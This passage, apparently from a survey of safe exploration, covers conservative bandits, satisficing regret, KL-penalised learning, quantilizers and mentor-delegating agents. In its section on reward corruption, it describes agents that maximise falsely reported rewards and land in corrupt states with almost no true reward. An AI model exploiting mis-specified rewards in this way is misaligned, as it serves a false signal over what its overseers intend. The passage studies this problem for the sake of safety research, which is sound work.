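The charge matters more in a short run. At α = 0.01, the first term (the charge) is about 39 for any number of rounds, while the second (ordinary regret) is 44 over 10,000 rounds and 441 over a million. The charge is therefore nearly as large as ordinary regret over 10,000 rounds, but less than a tenth of it over a million.

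The upper and lower bounds have the same form but are numerically far apart. For a million rounds at α = 0.1, the upper bound's two terms are about 31,000 and 19,000 before any constant multipliers, while the lower bound is 441. We therefore know much more from the theorems about how the charge grows than about how large it is.

Wu and colleagues measured the loss in simulations, averaging about 4,000 runs for each setting. The default earned 0.5 on average, one better action earned 0.6 and three worse ones earned 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds, Conservative UCB fell further behind ordinary UCB the closer α was to zero. With α fixed at 0.1, it eventually did nearly as well. Having to learn the default's average reward along the way made little difference. They also tested Unbalanced MOSS, which satisfies the constraint only at the end of the run. It had low regret because it could explore early,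 but it broke the constraint in the early rounds.

### Changing rewards and individual visitors

The one-time loss is larger when actions don't have fixed average rewards. In the adversarial version of the problem, an opponent who knows the agent's strategy but can't predict its random choices sets the rewards of all the alternatives. Wu and colleagues' algorithm for this case has a one-time loss of order KL²/(αμ₀)², so halving α quadruples it. They don't know whether a better algorithm or analysis could reduce this loss.

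In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) study a version of the problem in which the best action can vary from one visitor to the next. They describe each action by numerical features, such as the match between an advertisement and a visitor's interests, and assume that expected reward is a weighted sum of the features. Their algorithm, CLUCB, learns the weights. It plays the most promising action only if the constraint would hold under the worst weights consistent with the data, and otherwise follows the company's existing policy. Its regret is that of the ordinary algorithm, which grows roughly as √T over T rounds, plus a fixed amount that doesn't depend on T.

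An invented example shows why the number of default rounds an agent needs stops growing, and why it can depend on the inverse square of the allowance. Suppose that m experiments can put the agent at most 10√m behind the default, and that the constraint allows a loss of 0.05 per round. The agent then needs 200√m − m rounds of the default to stay within the constraint. This number peaks at 10,000 when m is 10,000, and falls to zero when m reaches 40,000. Beyond that point, the total allowance exceeds the largest possible loss, so the agent never has to return to the default. If the allowance is only 0.025 per round, the peak is 40,000 rounds, four times as many.

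In practice, much of the extra regret comes from how pessimistically the algorithm estimates its budget. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) ran a version of Conservative UCB that was given its true budget. Its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's, while the real algorithm's was much higher. Their improved algorithm estimates the budget from the rewards it actually received, minus a margin for luck, instead of adding up pessimistic estimates for every past action as older algorithms do. When the most promising action is too risky, it also chooses the most promising action that fits the budget, and falls back on the default only if none does.

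They tested the changes on 70 random problems with ten actions each, over a million rounds with α = 0.05. The new algorithm cut regret by more than 51% on every problem. They also used a dataset of joke ratings to simulate a service learning a new user's taste from 40 jokes. With the tenth-best joke as the default and α = 0.01, the new algorithm's regret was less than half that of CLUCB.

Checking the constraint less often reduces the charge further. Garcelon and colleagues note that a manager is more likely to look at results every few days than after every visitor. An agent that has to satisfy the constraint only at these checkpoints can fall behind between them and then recover. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the charge disappears from the regret bound if the checkpoints are far enough apart. Wu and colleagues' lower bound holds even if the constraint applies only in the last round,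 but the two results are consistent because ordinary regret over such long intervals is larger than the charge.

### Tasks with many steps

The result carries over to reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect the situations it faces later. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents algorithms whose regret grows as √T, both for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps and those that continue indefinitely. These algorithms use a learned model of the environment to work out what the baseline policy would have earned, which the agent must know.

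Yang and colleagues (2022) also found a general way to turn a lower bound for unrestricted learners into one for conservative learners. If every learner has to lose some amount in order to learn, a conservative learner must first build up an allowance of that size by following the baseline policy. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the one-time charge is of order H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)), where κ is the loss per episode that the constraint tolerates and Δ₀ is the difference per episode between the best policy and the baseline. One of their algorithms achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

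All these constraints apply to the total so far, so a long run of good episodes can offset a terrible one. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the agent's policy to have an expected reward above a threshold in every episode, so a surplus from earlier episodes doesn't count.

Their algorithm, StepMix, experiments within an episode instead. It considers policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and then switch to the most promising behaviour, and it pessimistically estimates what each would earn. It finds the earliest switch that is safe and mixes that policy with the next riskier one, so that the pessimistic estimate for the mixture exactly meets the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.2, and the pessimistic estimates are 2.3 for switching after three steps and 1.8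 for switching after two. At the third step, the agent then chooses the promising behaviour 20% of the time and the baseline's action otherwise. As its estimates improve, it can switch earlier, until it no longer needs the baseline.

Li and colleagues show that the stricter rule still adds only an amount of regret that doesn't grow with the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms for more general constraints on each episode multiplied the whole regret by 1/κ. The table compares the added regret in these bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. In it, μ₀ is the lowest average reward of the default policy in the contextual case.

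| Setting | Where the constraint applies | Charge | Effect of halving the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average rewards | Total so far | K/(αμ₀) | Doubles |
| Adversarial rewards | Total so far | K/(αμ₀)² | Quadruples |
| Rewards that depend on d features | Total so far | d²/(αμ₀)² | Quadruples |
| Many-step tasks | Total so far | H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) | Between doubling and quadrupling |
| Many-step tasks | Every episode | H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ) | Between doubling and quadrupling |

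Li and colleagues call their result near-optimal because its one-time loss is within a constant factor of Yang and colleagues' lower bound. That factor can be large. Even without the S/κ term, it is 1 + Δ₀/κ, which is 11 if the best policy earns 1 more than the baseline and the constraint allows the agent to earn 0.1 less than the baseline. It isn't clear whether the stricter constraint has to cause that much loss, since the lower bound is for the weaker one.

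In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix reached the best policy without violating the constraint, while an unrestricted algorithm violated it in early episodes. StepMix followed the baseline at first and took longer to reach the best policy when the threshold was higher. In a smaller test, one of the earlier algorithms never left the baseline, so its regret kept growing.

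### Protecting a baseline almost completely

A constraint with α = 0.1 would allow Zonlex to lose 5 cents on every visitor forever. Conservative UCB doesn't do this, but *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that the constraint alone wouldn't prevent it. Recent work therefore aims for a much stronger guarantee, under which the agent's total loss relative to the baseline stays constant or nearly constant.

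If the baseline always takes the same action, such a guarantee makes learning very slow. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves this for a choice between a familiar action and one alternative that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Suppose the agent must never lose more than 10 units on average against the familiar action, and the alternative differs from it by 1/220 per round. If the alternative is worse, the agent can try it only about 2,200 times, but it would need tens of thousands of trials to tell reliably whether the alternative is better or worse. Over a billion rounds, the agent can forgo at least 300,000 units if the alternative is better.

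A baseline that takes every action some of the time avoids this problem, because following it also produces evidence about the alternatives. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) assumes the baseline gives every action a probability of at least δ. The algorithm then loses at most 1 unit in total, on average, against the baseline, however many rounds it plays. Its regret against the best single action over T rounds grows roughly as √T/δ.

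The algorithm mixes the baseline with an ordinary learner, which at first gets only a tiny weight. When the data show that the baseline is doing much worse than the best action, the algorithm restarts the learner with twice the weight. By then the mixture has outperformed the baseline by enough to cover the larger risk of the next phase. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. Müller and colleagues' algorithm can exploit a predictable opponent while risking only a fixed loss against a good one.

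This protection multiplies regret by a factor that depends on δ. Müller and colleagues prove that any algorithm with a constant loss against the baseline can have regret of order √(T/δ). With two actions and δ = 0.01, regret is between about 10 and 100 times √T, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Unlike the one-time addition in Wu and colleagues' result, the extra loss keeps growing with ordinary regret. If the baseline never takes some actions, the algorithm can ignore them and keep its protection, but its regret is then measured only against the best remaining action.

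Hu and colleagues weaken the condition for actions that consist of several parts. For example, a delivery company chooses a whole route but sees the delay on each road along it. The baseline then has to use every road sometimes, but not every route, so the agent can discover that a route nobody has driven is the fastest. The loss against the baseline grows only with the logarithm of T. When the agent picks one option at a time, losses lie between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.1, the bound on that loss is 56 units over a million rounds and 76 over a billion. These bounds apply to the average over the algorithm's random choices, so a single run could do worse. A conservative constraint with α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5 would allow a loss of 50,000 over the first million rounds.

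### Harm that the reward does not show

The main objection to this line of work is that it assumes the agent can measure its losses, that those losses have a known limit, and that the agent can later make up for them. The first assumption leaves out the hidden harm that quantilizers are meant to guard against.

The other two assumptions matter even when the reward is accurate. Conservative UCB assumes that every action earns at least zero on average. If a new page could bring a $10,000 fine, Zonlex would have to set aside 5 cents from each of 200,000 visitors before showing the page once. An agent also can't earn back a loss that ends its work, as in the traps described earlier.

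Li and colleagues suggest that a constraint on every episode could keep a robot from being damaged while it learns to walk. But their constraint is on expected reward, which is a weaker protection. Suppose a way of walking earns 3 per episode but has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, in which case it earns nothing. Its expected reward is 2.97, so it passes a threshold of 2.2 in every episode, yet the robot would have a 63% chance of being wrecked within 100 episodes.

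Supporters can reply that the theorems work well for a narrower problem. Many companies mainly fear losing revenue, which they measure all the time and can recover, and for them caution sacrifices little revenue in the long run. Designers who also worry about hidden harm could add a quantilizer's cap to the conservative constraint. The cap would bring back the q/p limit on discovery, but the revenue constraint itself would still sacrifice little in the long run.

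The condition in the newer work also gives some protection against hidden harm. If the baseline takes every action with probability at least δ, then no policy can make any action more than 1/δ times as likely. With δ = 0.1, even an unrestricted learner can cause at most ten times the baseline's expected hidden harm. People have also had many chances to notice what each action does, since the baseline takes all of them regularly. But this protection is weak when δ is small, which is also when Müller and colleagues' lower bound implies slow learning. For dangerous actions that the baseline almost never takes, these theorems guarantee neither protection from hidden harm nor fast learning.

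## The case that a modest goal is cheaper to learn

Conservative constraints limit how an agent explores but still let it aim for the best action. Another group of theorems covers agents that aim only for a good action. Such an agent can stop looking once it has found one, whereas an agent that must be sure it has the best action has to compare that action with every close rival. On this view, a mild goal can speed up learning because the agent has less to find out.

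### Satisficing regret

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" in 1956 for settling on an acceptable option instead of searching for the best one. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of an operator who tunes a cloud service and can accept any setting that finishes 99% of requests on time.

Satisficing regret counts only shortfalls below such a threshold. If S is the threshold and r(A_t) is the average reward of the action taken in round t, then

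satisficing regret = sum over t of max{S − r(A_t), 0}

An action worth more than S adds nothing to satisficing regret, so a very good action can't make up for a bad one. With S = 0.7, an agent that alternates between actions worth 0.9 and 0.5 earns 0.7 on average, but its satisficing regret still grows by 0.2 every second round.

Feng and colleagues credit Russo and Van Roy (2022) with one of the first versions of this measure. In that version, later rewards counted for less, and the agent knew in advance how far the threshold lay below the best reward. More recent theorems require neither condition.

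Ordinary regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. An agent that wants the best action can never completely stop trying the others, because a better one may have done poorly by chance. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) pointed out that regret can stay bounded if the agent may settle for an action once it is confident enough that the action clears the threshold.

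### A thousand settings, most of them good

An invented example shows how much searching a modest goal can save. Suppose the cloud service has 1,000 possible settings, and each request earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. One setting succeeds 80% of the time, 899 succeed 79% of the time, and 100 succeed 50% of the time. Telling an 80% setting from a 79% one with reasonable confidence takes about 13,000 trials of each. Testing all 900 good settings this way takes almost 12 million trials. Finding the best one would probably take more, because some of the 79% settings will score above their true rate by chance.

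An operator who is content with a 70% success rate can pick a setting at random, try it 100 times and keep it if it succeeds more than 70 times. A setting that succeeds 79% of the time has about a 98% chance of passing this test, and one that succeeds 50% of the time almost never passes. The search usually ends after the first 100 trials. Its expected satisficing regret is about 2, because the operator has a one in ten chance of starting with a bad setting, which falls 0.2 short of the target in each of its 100 trials.

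Satisficing saves the operator far less reward than time. Most of the full search's 12 million trials use settings that earn only 0.01 less than the best, and the satisficing operator loses the same 0.01 on every request after settling. The full search loses extra reward only on the 100 bad settings. If rejecting each of them takes 30 trials that lose 0.3 apiece, the search loses 900 units in total. Once it finds the best setting, the operator earns 0.01 more per request and makes up the 900 units within 90,000 requests.

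The 100-trial test also has a flaw. A bad setting has a tiny chance of passing, and the operator would then keep it forever, so expected satisficing regret still grows in proportion to time. Feng and colleagues' algorithm, SELECT, avoids this by never ending the test. With a finite number of actions, stage i of the algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for 4^i rounds, then picks one of those rounds at random. The action taken in that round becomes the candidate.
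2. It takes the candidate action another 4^i times.
3. It stays with the candidate for as long as the low end of the candidate's confidence range is at least S. If the low end falls below S, the next stage begins.

SELECT is stricter than the 100-trial test. After n trials, the low end of the range is the average reward minus √(4·log(n)/n). A 79% setting needs about 4,100 trials before that margin shrinks to 0.09.

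Feng and colleagues prove that if some action clears the threshold S, SELECT's expected satisficing regret stays below a constant of order K/Δ, apart from logarithmic factors, however long it runs. K is the number of actions, and Δ is the difference between the best action's reward and S. They also prove that every algorithm must have regret of order K/Δ in some problem, so halving Δ roughly doubles the regret. As S approaches the best reward, K/Δ grows until a second bound, of order √(KT) over T rounds, is smaller. This is the usual bound for ordinary regret, and SELECT's ordinary regret meets it if no action clears the threshold.

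In the example, K/Δ is 10,000, although the simple test lost only about 2. The figure is so much larger because the theorem also has to cover problems in which very few settings are good enough, where a satisficing agent may have to try most of them. A modest goal helps when many actions meet the standard and the agent would otherwise waste time ranking them, but it doesn't make a rare action easier to find.

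An algorithm whose average loss is constant can also have occasional very bad runs. Feng and colleagues show that SELECT can lose an amount proportional to the length of the run, and that the probability of this falls only slowly as runs get longer. A modified version with slower-growing stages and wider confidence ranges makes such runs much rarer while keeping the average loss constant.

Satisficing is a weak form of mildness, though. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action has no satisficing regret, provided that action clears the threshold. The measure therefore allows an agent to stop early but doesn't require it to, and it doesn't limit unmeasured harm.

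### Logarithmic regret under a KL penalty

KL penalties keep the agent near a base policy, and they can also make learning easier. In the hardest bandit problems, ordinary regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that regret measured against the best KL-penalised policy can grow only logarithmically.

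Their algorithm is called KL-UCB. Ji and colleagues give a simpler version for K separate actions, which does the following in every round:

1. It computes the average reward of each action so far.
2. It adds a bonus of √(2·log(TK/δ)/N) to each average and caps the result at 1. N is the number of times it has taken the action, and δ sets the chance of error that the designers accept.
3. It puts these optimistic rewards into the KL formula in place of the true ones.
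4. It draws an action at random from the resulting policy and observes the reward.

With ten actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the bonus is 0.64 for an action taken 100 times and 0.064 for one taken 10,000 times. Zhao and colleagues' version also handles problems where the best action depends on the situation. It fits a reward function to the past data, and the bonus is larger where the functions that still fit the data disagree more. With high probability, its regret is at most of order

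(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ)

where N is now the number of candidate reward functions, and d measures how often new data can still surprise the agent. They prove a similar bound for tasks with H steps, with an extra factor of H².

The logarithm comes from how the two kinds of agent respond to small mistakes. Suppose one action earns 0.05 more than another, but the agent's estimate of the difference is off by 0.1, so it believes the worse action earns 0.05 more. A maximiser always takes the worse action and loses 0.05 per round. A KL-penalised agent with β = 1 and an even base policy takes the better action 48.75% of the time instead of the optimal 51.25%, which lowers its penalised score by about 0.00125 per round.

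If the difference and the error are both ten times smaller, the maximiser's loss is also ten times smaller, but the penalised agent's loss is a hundred times smaller. The penalised score is a curve with a rounded top, so a policy slightly to one side of the top scores almost as well. The penalised agent's loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, divided by β.

An agent's error after t observations is typically about 1/√t. Over a million rounds, errors of that size add up to about 2,000, which is twice the square root of a million. Their squares are 1/t and add up to about 14, which is close to the natural logarithm of a million. Earlier proofs did not use the penalty at this step and added up the errors themselves. Zhao and colleagues used it, which let them add up the squares instead. The algorithm's bonus also helps their proof by making nearly all the estimates too high.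 One term in the formula for the loss can then only reduce the loss, so they can leave that term out.

For K separate actions, Ji and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of order K·log²(T)/β and a lower bound of order K·log(T)/β. Both bounds grow tenfold when β is divided by ten, and they differ only by a factor of log T, so the dependence on β can't be an artifact of the proof. Once β falls below about √(K/T), the penalty is too weak to matter, and regret grows as √(KT) again.

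### What the benchmark leaves out

These bounds compare the agent with the best penalised policy, so they leave out the performance gap. The table shows both the learning term and the performance gap for Zonlex, with the same two pages and base policy as before. The learning term is K/β, or √(KT) where that is smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the first four rows, Ji and colleagues' lower bound would multiply this term by about 14 and their upper bound by about 190, again ignoring constants.

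| β | Performance gap over a million visitors | Learning term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $261,000 | 2 |
| 0.1 | $93,000 | 20 |
| 0.05 | $6,500 | 40 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 200 |
| 0.001 | almost 0 | 1,414 |

The agent with β = 1 has the least to learn because its goal hardly depends on which page is better. It shows the new page to 13% of visitors when it is sure of the rewards, and to 10% when it has no information about them.

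An ordinary learner would also do well here, though a middle value such as 0.01 seems to offer the best of both. The new page is clearly better, and standard UCB also has logarithmic regret when the best action is well ahead of the others. The √(KT) rate applies to problems in which the actions are almost equal. Suppose two actions differ by only 0.0014, so that it is hard to tell which is better even after a million rounds. A penalised agent with β = 1 and an even base policy takes each about half the time. Over those million rounds it loses about 700 units compared with always taking the better action, which is of the same order as √(KT). No algorithm can beat the √(KT) rate for ordinary regret in such problems. KL-UCB has logarithmic regret there because its regret is measured against a benchmark policy that itself gives up about as much reward as an ordinary learner would lose.

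The 20-step lock shows how far apart the two measures can be. If opening it earns 1 and β = 1, even the best penalised policy almost never opens it. An agent that followed the base policy for a million attempts without learning anything would have a penalised regret of about 0.7, but its regret against a policy that knows the combination would be about a million. So a bound can guarantee fast learning under a KL penalty even though a mild agent may take extremely long to discover a rare success.

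### Exploring without a bonus

If the penalty is strong enough, an agent may not need to explore on purpose. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, as many chatbots do in training. In each round, the agent draws one answer from its current policy and one from the base policy, and a person picks the better one. The agent then fits a model of the person's preferences to all the comparisons so far and adopts the policy that scores best under that model after the penalty. They call this greedy sampling because the agent uses its estimates directly, without adding a bonus for uncertainty.

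In an ordinary bandit, a greedy agent may never take the best action again if that action does badly in its first few trials. Under a KL penalty with weight β, and with rewards between 0 and 1, no action's probability can fall below exp(−1/β) times its probability under the base policy. The agent therefore keeps trying every action that the base policy takes, and it eventually corrects its mistake.

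Wu, Yang and colleagues prove that this agent's regret also grows logarithmically, but with an extra factor of exp(1/β), which grows very fast as β shrinks. Ji and colleagues list the algorithm's full dependence on β as exp(2/β)/β, which is larger still. The factor exp(1/β) also caps how much the penalty lets an action's probability rise, so the guarantee for greedy sampling is good only when the limit on hidden harm is also fairly tight.

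In simulations with six actions, greedy sampling learned at nearly the same rate as methods with added exploration, although its total regret was slightly higher. Wu, Yang and colleagues ran these tests only at β = 1, the setting most favorable to greedy sampling in theory. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) compares the two approaches as β changes. Under a strong penalty, the base policy's randomness provides enough exploration, and the regret bound no longer depends explicitly on the measure d in Zhao and colleagues' result. As the penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on fewer actions, and deliberate exploration gives the better bound.

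### When the reward is wrong

All of these results assume that the reward is worth learning. If it is wrong, an agent that learns it quickly just starts doing the wrong thing sooner. Everitt and colleagues support this argument with the study described earlier, in which some states are corrupt and report false rewards. Their quantilising agent settles in a random state whose observed reward reaches a threshold. Its long-run average regret per step, in true reward and against a fully informed policy, is at most

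1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

In this formula, |S| is the total number of states and q is the number of corrupt states, not the fraction q that defines a quantilizer elsewhere.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, with rewards between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common: for any level x, at most a fraction x of the states have a reward below x. The best reward threshold is 1 − √(q/|S|), where q is the number of corrupt states and |S| is the total number of states. Here that is about 0.968, and at least 32 states reach it. The agent picks the corrupt state at most about 3% of the time, and otherwise earns at least 0.968. Its expected true reward is therefore at least 0.94 per step, so its regret is at most about 0.06, the figure given earlier. The regret bound rises quickly with corruption, to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are.

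An agent that maximises observed reward can have an average regret of 0.999 in a world of this size. It goes wherever the reported reward is highest, and in the worst case that is a corrupt state with almost no true reward. An agent that treats the reports only as evidence about true reward can do equally badly, because it cannot check which reports are false and so still prefers one particular state.

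Everitt and colleagues also tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles, where one corrupt tile reported a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was 0.01. The quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 observed about the same reward, and its true average was 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilising agent's true average was between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold, so the protection depends on good states being plentiful.

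A KL penalty doesn't necessarily give this protection. In another of their examples, one action leads to an honest state worth almost 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state where the reported reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. If the base policy chooses evenly among 100 actions, a KL-penalised agent picks the corrupt state at least 99% of the time. KL-UCB would learn that policy with very little regret on the reported reward. A quantilising agent that chooses between the two states would pick the honest one half the time. The penalised agent does better if its base policy comes from people who avoid the corrupt state. If they go there 1% of the time and β = 1, the agent goes there less than 3% of the time.

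Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that a mild agent learns faster or explores safely. Their agent's random walk takes it through every corrupt state, and if rewards are noisy, the agent has to visit each state many times. The bound ignores the time this takes because it averages loss over an unlimited future. They call the agent extremely inefficient in its use of data.

A more modest search could keep the guarantee in worlds where the agent can go directly to any state. The agent could visit states in random order and stay in the first one whose observed reward is at least 0.968. Everitt and colleagues don't consider this agent, but their bound still applies because it is equally likely to end up in any of the states that meet the threshold. It would visit about 30 states on average, instead of 1,000. If it had to wander from state to state, however, it could end up in a corrupt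 state near its starting point more often than in other states that meet the threshold, and the bound would fail. Even with direct access, the agent would have to enter those 30 or so states without knowing whether it could leave them again.

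## The case for asking a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

Theorems about regret usually assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, either because it can always get back to where it was or because the task starts over. If some mistakes can't be undone, the agent can't safely learn about an unfamiliar action by taking it. Asking a mentor lets the agent learn without trying everything itself, but this takes the mentor's time, and often the only guarantee is that the agent will do about as well as the mentor.

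### Two unknown actions

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest version of the difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent can go left or right. One direction leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which.

Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per round, and the agent goes left with probability x. If left is bad, the agent ends up in Hell with probability x, and if right is bad, with probability 1 − x. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the two worlds the agent has at least a 50% chance of losing all its reward. Over a million rounds, its expected regret in that world, measured against the best policy, is about 500,000 or more. A better algorithm can't reduce this, because the agent can only find out which world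 it is in by choosing.

The problem also arises for an agent that is already doing well. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that gets a reward of 1 per round for as long as it repeats one of its two actions, while the other action permanently ends its rewards. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, it has to guess in the first round.

Researchers often avoid the problem by using an easier benchmark, comparing the agent with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. By that measure, an agent in Hell has no regret, because every action there gives the same reward. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret of this kind across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

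Neither quantilizers nor conservative constraints solve the problem of irreversible mistakes. A quantilizer may still make such a mistake if its base policy sometimes does, and a conservative constraint relies on the agent earning back its losses, which a trap prevents.

### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even a forgiving benchmark can require fatal exploration. The benchmark is "strong asymptotic optimality", which means that in any environment a computer program could simulate, the agent's expected future reward approaches, with probability 1, the best achievable from its current position.

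Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, such an agent will eventually either cause it or make it inaccessible. An event is accessible if recognisable situations keep recurring in which some fixed plan would bring it about with at least some minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. They call an agent that has lost this ability incapacitated, since an advanced agent would have to lose a great many of its options before none of them could destroy it.

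The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. The proof uses a second environment that does contain one. Suppose the agent tries some plan, such as pressing a red button, exactly 50 times and never again. A program can simulate a world that matches the real one until the 51st press and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's observations would be the same in both worlds, so it would stop after 50 presses in the second world too. It would never reach the heaven there, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal in that world. The same argument works for any number of presses, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep pressing the button forever.

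If each press has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of destruction is at least 63% after 1,000 presses and 99.995% after 10,000. It approaches 100% as the agent keeps pressing.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens, so it might come long after anyone would have stopped running the agent. The theorem also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable world in advance, and designers who know that the button leads to no heaven could tell the agent so. But it does apply to three agents that researchers had already designed and that Cohen and colleagues discuss, including one based on the random-draw method that Song and colleagues used for comparison. (Two of the three meet a weaker standard based on average performance and are covered by a slightly weaker theorem.) All three keep trying everything even if a heaven does exist.

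An agent that wants to survive in a dangerous world therefore has to give up the certainty of eventually finding the best behaviour. A quantilizer already lacks that certainty if its base policy never takes some action, and so do some agents that simply maximise expected reward according to their beliefs. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second action gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onward, or never. The agent weights each step 10% less than the one before. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable, even though the agent may miss something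 better.

### Delegating the doubtful actions

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand over any decision that it can't show to be safe. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes how actions change the environment and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. It begins by treating them as equally likely, then does the following:

1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, it picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current probability and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
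2. In each round, it checks the action that this policy recommends. If every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state, the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise it delegates. The mentor acts, and the agent observes both the action and its result.
4. It updates the probabilities of all the hypotheses and discards any that fall below a cut-off η.
5. If it has discarded the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates when none does.

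The agent doesn't need a description of a trap, because it treats an action as safe if the mentor might take it. The mentor therefore has to satisfy two conditions in every state. The mentor must never take an action that permanently destroys value, and must have a probability greater than some minimum ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. A mentor who avoids traps and otherwise chooses at random can satisfy both. The agent can then do far better than its mentor, and Kosoy measures the agent's regret against the best policy for the true environment.

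Delegation becomes rare because the agent delegates only when its hypotheses differ on what the mentor might do. Each time it delegates, watching the mentor provides at least a minimum amount of information, and the total amount to learn is limited because the list of hypotheses is finite.

Kosoy's agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, which gives it an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of times it delegates to its mentor grows as the 1/4 power. Ignoring constant factors, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 rounds loses about 10% of the most it could earn and delegates about ten times. With a horizon of 100 million rounds, it loses about 1% and delegates about 100 times. So as the horizon grows, the number of delegations rises slowly and the share of reward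 lost falls.

The constants can be large enough to make these figures meaningless in practice. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and ten actions, ε is 0.1, and Kosoy's measure of the loss from a recoverable mistake is 9. The formula then multiplies the regret by about 147, and by a further constant that Kosoy doesn't specify. Even if that constant is 1, the bound for a horizon of 100 million rounds is 147 million, which is more than the agent could lose. The bound falls to 10% of the possible reward only at a horizon of about 4.6 trillion rounds. The corresponding factor for delegations is about 560, which raises 100 delegations to 56,000. Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples both factors, and a realistic agent would need far more than ten hypotheses.

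The agent can still fall into a trap. It discards unlikely hypotheses so that it doesn't have to delegate forever over remote possibilities, and occasionally it discards the true one. With ten hypotheses and a cut-off of 1%, the probability of this mistake is at most 9%. A lower cut-off makes the agent safer but requires more delegation.

### A pessimistic agent

A finite list of hypotheses seems unrealistic for an agent that works in the open world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list, which can include every environment that a program could simulate. Their agent collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

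To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, then calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. The mentor acts instead if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero whatever it does.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn from the same position, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has never happened before. Designers don't have to describe the event, but it must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

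This proof uses a model that predicts a terrible outcome, rather than an excellent one as in the earlier proof. For any event that has not yet happened, one can write a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can count against this model before the event, so if β is high enough, the agent continues to take it into account. The worst-case reward for any policy that causes the event right away is therefore zero, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

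The level of pessimism this requires can be extreme. The bound on the probability that the agent causes the event is

(1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is the initial probability of the imagined hell divided by w. If both are 0.001, a bound of 1% requires β = 0.99999999, and β = 0.95 guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by having the mentor choose the actions for a while before the agent starts. That would not raise c.

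Pessimism discourages new successes as well as new disasters, just as a quantilizer's cap does. In the earlier example of the 20-step lock, opening the lock is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never do it unless the mentor did so first. Once the mentor had opened it without harm, the agent could repeat the sequence.

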